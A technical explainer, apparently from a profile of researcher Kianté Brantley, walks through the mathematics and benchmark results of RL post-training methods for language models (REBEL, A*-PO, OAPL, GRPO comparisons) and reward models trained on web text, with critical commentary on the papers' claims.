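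REBEL does not use a value network or clipping, but it still needs a reward model. In the summarization experiments, it also kept a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### The objective and its best solution

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the current policy gives to an answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. REBEL treats the whole answer as one action. In each round, it seeks a new policy π that maximizes

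(average reward under π) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ p)

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. A larger value of the setting η weakens the penalty on this divergence, which lets the policy move further in one round.

This problem has an exact solution, which researchers knew long before REBEL. The best policy, q, is

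q(y) = p(y) × e^(η r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × e^(η r(y)) over every possible answer, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why q is best, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(y) = (1/η) × [ln Z + ln(q(y)/p(y))]

Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective into

(1/η) × [ln Z − KL(π ‖ q)]

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL(π ‖ q) is zero, which happens only when π equals q.

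The trouble is Z. Computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, and there are far too many. But Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If a and b are two such answers, subtracting the formula for r(b) from the one for r(a) cancels ln Z:

r(a) − r(b) = (1/η) × [ln(q(a)/p(a)) − ln(q(b)/p(b))]

The remaining terms are easy to compute, so REBEL samples two answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains the new policy to make the right-hand side match the left, with the squared difference as the loss. The new policy then becomes p, and the process repeats. DPO uses the same cancellation, but with labels for the better and worse answer instead of the two rewards.

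Suppose η is 1 and the reward model gives 0.8 to "The library shuts at two on Friday" and 0.3 to "The library is closing on Friday". The difference is 0.5, so the odds of the first sentence against the second should rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the current policy writes the two equally often, the new one should write the first in about 62% of the cases where it writes either. The loss starts at 0.5², or 0.25, falls to zero when the policy reaches that share, and rises again if the policy goes past it. If the rewards were 0.80 and 0.79, the odds should change by only 1%, but DPO would use the same label in both cases.

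Gao and colleagues proved that if REBEL predicts reward differences with an average squared error of ε, then after T rounds at least one of its policies falls short of a comparison policy by no more than roughly √(1/T) + √(Cε). C is large if the comparison policy favours answers that rarely appear in the training samples. In the main experiments, both answers in each pair came from the current policy, so the guarantee is weak when the comparison policy favours good answers that the current policy almost never generates.

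### How REBEL did against PPO and DPO

The first test was to summarize Reddit posts, using Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. These are the percentages of comparisons that the model won:

| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
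| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

REBEL clearly beat DPO at every model size. It led PPO by about three points on the two smaller models, but its half-point lead on the largest is well within random variation. The team also took the PPO figure for that model from another group's paper. REBEL ran faster than PPO and used less memory, though plain DPO needed even less time and memory.

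REBEL's lead over PPO depended on choosing η well. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL's win rate was 70.2% with η at 1, but 59.9% at 0.7 and 62.5% at 2, both below PPO. On the two smaller model sizes, REBEL also moved slightly further from the starting model than PPO did.

The second main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. In their introduction, Gao and colleagues report 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 8.16 out of 10 on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to GPT-4-Turbo's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions. The detailed results in the same version of the paper differ, apparently because they come from a later run with another reward model. In those results, the original model scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval, DPO 44.9% and REBEL 48.3% after one round, with DPO and REBEL trained on the same answers.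 On MT-Bench the three were almost level, at 8.10, 8.11 and 8.13. The paper has no PPO result for Llama-3, so the evidence that REBEL can match PPO comes from tests on summarization and image generation. In the image test, REBEL learned faster at first and finished about level with PPO.

More training rounds didn't reliably improve Llama-3. A second round raised its AlpacaEval score to 50.0%, but its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 to 30.4. The team suspects the model overfit to the training prompts.

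The Llama-3 run is also a weak test of the theory. The team set η to a million in the first round, and at that value even a reward difference of 0.001 requires the odds to change by a factor of e^1000, which no training run could approach. The loss must have pushed each pair of answers apart, harder when the rewards differed more, without reaching the derived solution.

Gao and colleagues left open whether a different loss would work better than the squared one. They also extended the method in theory to preferences that no single reward can represent, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but didn't test that version. Brantley returned to the KL-regularized objective at Harvard, where he and his co-authors developed another algorithm, A*-PO, based on the objective's exact solution.

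## Research at Harvard since 2024 and his stated aims

At Harvard, Brantley has kept working on the RL step of post-training, mostly with people who worked on REBEL. Much of the work has moved from summaries and chat to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. He has also co-written a paper on training reward models without human judgments.

### His aims, in his words and Kempner's

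The Kempner Institute says his research addresses "the misalignment issues" that systems based on foundation models often have, and that he hopes to reduce them with algorithms that learn from interactive feedback collected from outside sources. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Kempner doesn't define misalignment there, and the word can mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system working against its developers.

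Brantley gives his goal as "improving the decision-making capabilities of foundation models", both in *Kianté Brantley Bio* and on his University of Maryland page. The emphasis differs from Kempner's, since a model can get better at making decisions without getting closer to what people want. Web and news searches found no public statement by him on AI risk, safety or regulation.

### GRPO and answers a program can check

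A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. To train one on mathematics, developers usually compare its final answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They don't need a reward model, but that single number is the only feedback on thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage, a measure of how good the answer is for that prompt, by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about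 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Using a group takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate several long answers to every prompt at every training step, and is then trained on all of them.

### A*-PO: one answer per prompt

In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a way to train on a single answer per prompt without a value network. Their algorithm, A*-PO, is named after the usual symbol for the optimal advantage. The seven authors are listed alphabetically, so Brantley's name coming first doesn't show that he led the work. The paper gives contact addresses for Mingyu Chen, Zhaolin Gao and Wenhao Zhan.

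A*-PO starts from the same KL-regularized objective as REBEL, but it estimates the quantity Z instead of cancelling it. Z is an average over answers from the reference policy, and in A*-PO the reference policy never changes, so the team can sample some answers before training begins and use the result throughout. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (1/η in REBEL's terms), the optimal value of a prompt is

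V = β × ln(average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's answers)

Suppose the reference policy answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, and β is 1/2. Each right answer contributes e², or 7.39, and each wrong one contributes 1. The average is 2.60, and multiplying its logarithm, 0.95, by β gives a V of about 0.48. A right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.52 and a wrong one −0.48.

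Training then takes one answer y per prompt from the current policy π and minimizes

(β × ln(π(y)/p(y)) − (r(y) − V))²

where p is the reference policy. In the example, the loss is zero when every right answer is 2.8 times as probable as it was under the reference policy and every wrong one 0.38 times as probable. That raises the share of right answers from 25% to 71%. The KL penalty for moving so far is 0.23, and 0.71 − 0.23 is 0.48, the value that the formula gave before any training took place.

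In the experiments, the team set β to 1/2 for the value and 0.001 for the loss. With the second setting, the update no longer matches the exact solution, as also happened with the extreme η in REBEL's Llama-3 run. In the example, that setting would require every right answer to become about e^520 times as probable. The KL term hardly matters there, and the update is close to a much older method, which raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. The remaining new element is that the team computes the baseline in advance, with little compute.

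### How much A*-PO saves

Brantley and his co-authors trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 7,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. These are the results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. The training times include the time A*-PO takes to sample answers beforehand.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Peak memory used | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
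| No RL | – | – | 62.8% | 39.6% |
| PPO | 20.5 | 92.8% | 74.4% | 55.5% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 77.8% | 73.2% | 55.9% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 56.9% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.6% | 76.2% | 56.3% |

The time saving is large and recurs at the other model sizes. The accuracy is best read as a tie, since A*-PO leads PPO on MATH500 by nine questions out of 500 and REBEL is slightly ahead on AMC. In the competition runs, the abstract's figure of over 30% less memory holds only against REBEL on the two smaller models, and A*-PO used about as much memory as GRPO. Brantley and colleagues ran GRPO with two answers per prompt, the smallest group it can use. A bigger group would have taken more time but given GRPO a steadier average to compare answers with.

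A longer test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with up to 16,384 tokens of context. A*-PO took 49 hours, PPO 88 and GRPO 90, while REBEL ran out of memory. On four sets of competition problems, average accuracy over 32 attempts was 21.57% for A*-PO, 21.52% for PPO and 20.97% for GRPO. The paper describes A*-PO as outperforming the baselines, though its lead over PPO was only 0.05 points. On Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right, PPO led by 55.0% to 50.8%.

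The method depends on the reference policy sometimes getting the answer right. If all eight sampled answers are wrong, the estimated value is 0, a further wrong answer has an advantage of 0, and the policy being trained learns nothing until it happens to find a correct answer. The team therefore assumed that the reference policy has at least some minimum chance of solving every prompt. With this and a few more technical assumptions, they proved that the trained policy approaches the best one without any special method for exploring unusual answers. In the general theorem, the error shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it can take sixteen times as many.

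Brantley and colleagues think the condition is realistic, since they don't expect RL to teach a model to solve problems that it never solves in, say, 50 attempts. They also applied it to training by dropping every prompt that the reference policy had failed all eight times, which cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy on MATH500. This is a sensible way to save computer time, but it also means the method mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already sometimes solve.

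*Q#* (2025), by several of the same researchers, relies on the same condition but uses a different kind of method. It trains a separate network to estimate the value of each possible next token, then uses those estimates to guide the original model as it generates text.

### Why training data goes off-policy

In theory, PPO and GRPO are on-policy algorithms, as is A*-PO, so the policy learns from answers it has just generated. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that large training systems rarely achieve this. Brantley and Wen Sun are among the co-authors. Daniel Ritter, the first author, is a visiting PhD student from Cornell who works with Brantley, according to the Kempner Institute's *Daniel Ritter* page.

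But such systems use two programs, an inference engine that writes answers quickly and a trainer that updates the model. The two carry out the same calculations in slightly different ways, so they can assign different probabilities to a sentence even when both hold identical copies of the model. Usually the copies aren't identical either. Stopping the inference engine during every update wastes expensive hardware, so many developers let it keep writing answers with an older copy, which makes the data off-policy.

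The common correction to GRPO is importance sampling, which weights each token by the trainer's probability for it divided by the inference engine's. If the trainer gives a token 12% and the engine gives it 10%, the token counts 1.2 times. This is correct on average, but the weights can become extreme as the two policies differ more. Some versions use one weight for the whole answer, so a 1% difference in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens produces a factor of about 21,000. Developers therefore cap the weights, drop tokens with extreme weights, or discard whole answers. Others have tried to make the inference engine match the trainer exactly, but this slows the engine and doesn't correct the mismatch caused by using older copies of the model.

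### OAPL: training on old answers

Ritter and his co-authors left the data as they were and changed the loss. Their algorithm is OAPL, short for Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy, and it works as follows:

1. The trainer and the inference engine start with the same model.
2. The engine writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the rewards in the group give an estimate of V by A*-PO's formula.
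3. The trainer minimizes A*-PO's loss on those answers, with the engine's policy in place of the fixed reference policy.
4. After a set number of updates, the engine receives the new model, the system deletes the old answers, and the process repeats.

This can work because the best policy makes A*-PO's loss zero on every answer, whichever model wrote it. If V is exact, training on stale answers still leads to the same solution, without weights or clipping. The KL term also pulls the policy back when it moves too far from the engine's copy, which clipping can't do. However, OAPL needs more than one answer per prompt, unlike A*-PO. It also doesn't keep the policy close to the original model, because its reference policy changes during training.

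For the mathematics tests, the team trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. With OAPL, they updated the engine only every 50 steps, while GRPO, with importance sampling, used answers at most one step old. OAPL still did better on problems from three 2025 competitions (AIME, HMMT and BRUMO), whether the models had one, five or ten attempts. The paper's bar charts average the best accuracy from each of three training runs, which inflates the scores for both methods, but OAPL also did better in the curves covering the whole of training. OAPL remained stable with 100 steps between updates.

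GRPO's answers became much less varied during training and OAPL's didn't, which probably helped OAPL when several attempts were allowed. In a dispute about what RL does for reasoning, Yang Yue and others argued in 2025 that it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, so its advantage should vanish with enough attempts. In these tests, both methods beat the original model at every number of attempts up to 256. However, a few hundred attempts can't show that a problem was out of reach before training.

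### The comparison with DeepCoder

Ritter and colleagues then ran a more extreme test on programming. DeepCoder is a public coding model with 14 billion parameters, trained with a modified GRPO. The team had DeepCoder's starting model write eight answers to each of DeepCoder's training prompts, and removed the prompts it never solved. They trained on these fixed answers for one pass, about 400 updates, without refreshing the engine. The resulting model wrote new answers to 4,000 prompts, and they trained on those for four passes.

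The OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training on about 200,000 answers, compared with roughly 650,000 for DeepCoder. Some of DeepCoder's answers had a shorter length limit. Counting each of those as half lowers its total to about 580,000, still nearly three times as many as the OAPL model used.

The evidence that OAPL matches DeepCoder has two weaknesses. DeepCoder's developers had reported 60.6% on this test, but Ritter and his co-authors couldn't reproduce that figure when they tried to copy the settings and software, and they say others have had the same difficulty. Their comparison uses the lower score they measured. If something in the test setup lowered both models' scores, the comparison is still fair, but it doesn't show that OAPL reaches the published result. They also tested four versions of their model,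 one from each pass of the last round, and reported the best, so chance may have raised its score a little. Still, OAPL used so many fewer answers that neither problem could explain the difference.

### Does OAPL work for the reason given?

In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026), Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues at the advertising technology company Criteo accept that the method works but offer another explanation for why.

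Their argument turns on the fact that V is only an estimate. The loss sets a target probability for each answer. With an exact V, those targets add up to 1 over all possible answers and a policy can meet every one. With an estimate they generally don't, so the policy has to compromise. If ρ is the factor by which an answer's probability changes and A is its advantage, the compromise satisfies

ln ρ + τρ = A/β

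The number τ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When τ is zero, this is the usual exponential solution. If A/β is 5, for instance, the answer becomes 148 times as probable when τ is zero but only 3.7 times as probable when τ is 1. A positive τ therefore limits how much the policy favors answers that look very good, which is sensible when the only evidence is a handful of old samples. Sakhi and his co-authors call this pessimism. A negative τ makes the policy favor the best-looking answers even more than the exponential solution does.

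They proved that applying OAPL's formula with a single β and a small group pushes τ below zero, into the unstable range. But Ritter's team, like the A*-PO team before them, used a much larger β to estimate V than in the loss. A larger β brings V down towards the average reward, which raises all the advantages and makes τ positive. On this account, the larger β keeps OAPL stable. This is a good explanation for a setting that the earlier papers justify mainly by its results. It fits OAPL better than A*-PO, because the proof assumes that the older policy generated the training answers, and A*-PO trains on new ones.

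Sakhi and colleagues suggest dropping the second setting. They set the advantage to the reward minus the group's average, plus β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their version stayed stable with small values of β and with answers up to 256 updates old, while OAPL often collapsed or became erratic. However, the OAPL they tested used one β for both purposes, and under their theory that version should fail. The experiment therefore supports the theory but doesn't show that their fix beats OAPL as Ritter's team ran it.

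The papers agree that, in practice, RL can learn from old answers without importance weights, but they disagree about whether the exact solution to the KL-regularized problem is a major reason it can.

### Reward models from web text

Developers still need reward models, which are trained on human comparisons, to score answers that no program can check. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get comparisons from ordinary web pages instead. The paper's seven authors include Brantley and Sham Kakade, who also works at the Kempner Institute.

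The method cuts a passage in two and treats its real continuation as better than the continuation of another passage. Given "The library closes early on Friday because", the reward model should score "electricians are rewiring the reading room" above "the two triangles are similar". With 32 passages in a batch, each beginning has one right continuation and 31 wrong ones, so the batch provides 992 comparisons without human labelling. An added penalty keeps the scores from growing very large.

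The team used 11 million tokens of web text about mathematics. They tested the results on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model prefers the best of several answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. When the team cut the text only between sentences, the overall gain fell from 7.7 points to 0.8, probably because this left few wrong continuations from the same document. A continuation about triangles is much harder to reject after a sentence about angles than after one about a library.

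They also used a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge in GRPO. These are the accuracies of the two Llama models that learned from it, compared with the same judge before its web training and with a Skywork reward model trained on curated human and AI preferences:

| Judge during training | MATH, 3B model | MATH, 8B model | GSM8K, 3B model | GSM8K, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
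| No RL | 26.8% | 42.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen judge before web training | 39.9% | 42.8% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| Qwen judge after web training | 42.0% | 43.7% | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | 43.9% | 46.5% | 81.9% | 88.4% |

The web-trained judge performed respectably against Skywork. But on MATH, the smaller model improved by 15.2 points with the web-trained judge and by 13.1 points with a judge whose scoring layer still had random settings (second row). As Fan and colleagues point out, web training helped in every column, but it added only 0.7 to 2.1 points. Most of the smaller model's improvement on MATH must have come from something else, perhaps knowledge already in the Qwen model or the RL procedure itself.

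"Without human supervision" also describes only the training on web text. The Qwen judge started as an instruction-tuned model, which its developers had already trained to respond as people would like. The Llama model had no such training, so its result on RewardBench doesn't depend on earlier training of this kind.

Fan and colleagues say the method can reduce the cost of human feedback but doesn't replace it. The comparisons teach a model which text plausibly follows which. This covers much of what makes an answer good, including staying on the subject and following an argument, and may explain why mathematical text improved the safety scores at all. But the writer of a web page wrote only one continuation and never chose between two. The data don't show whether library users would prefer a summary that gives the closing time or one that gives the reason for it, so someone would still have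 to ask them.
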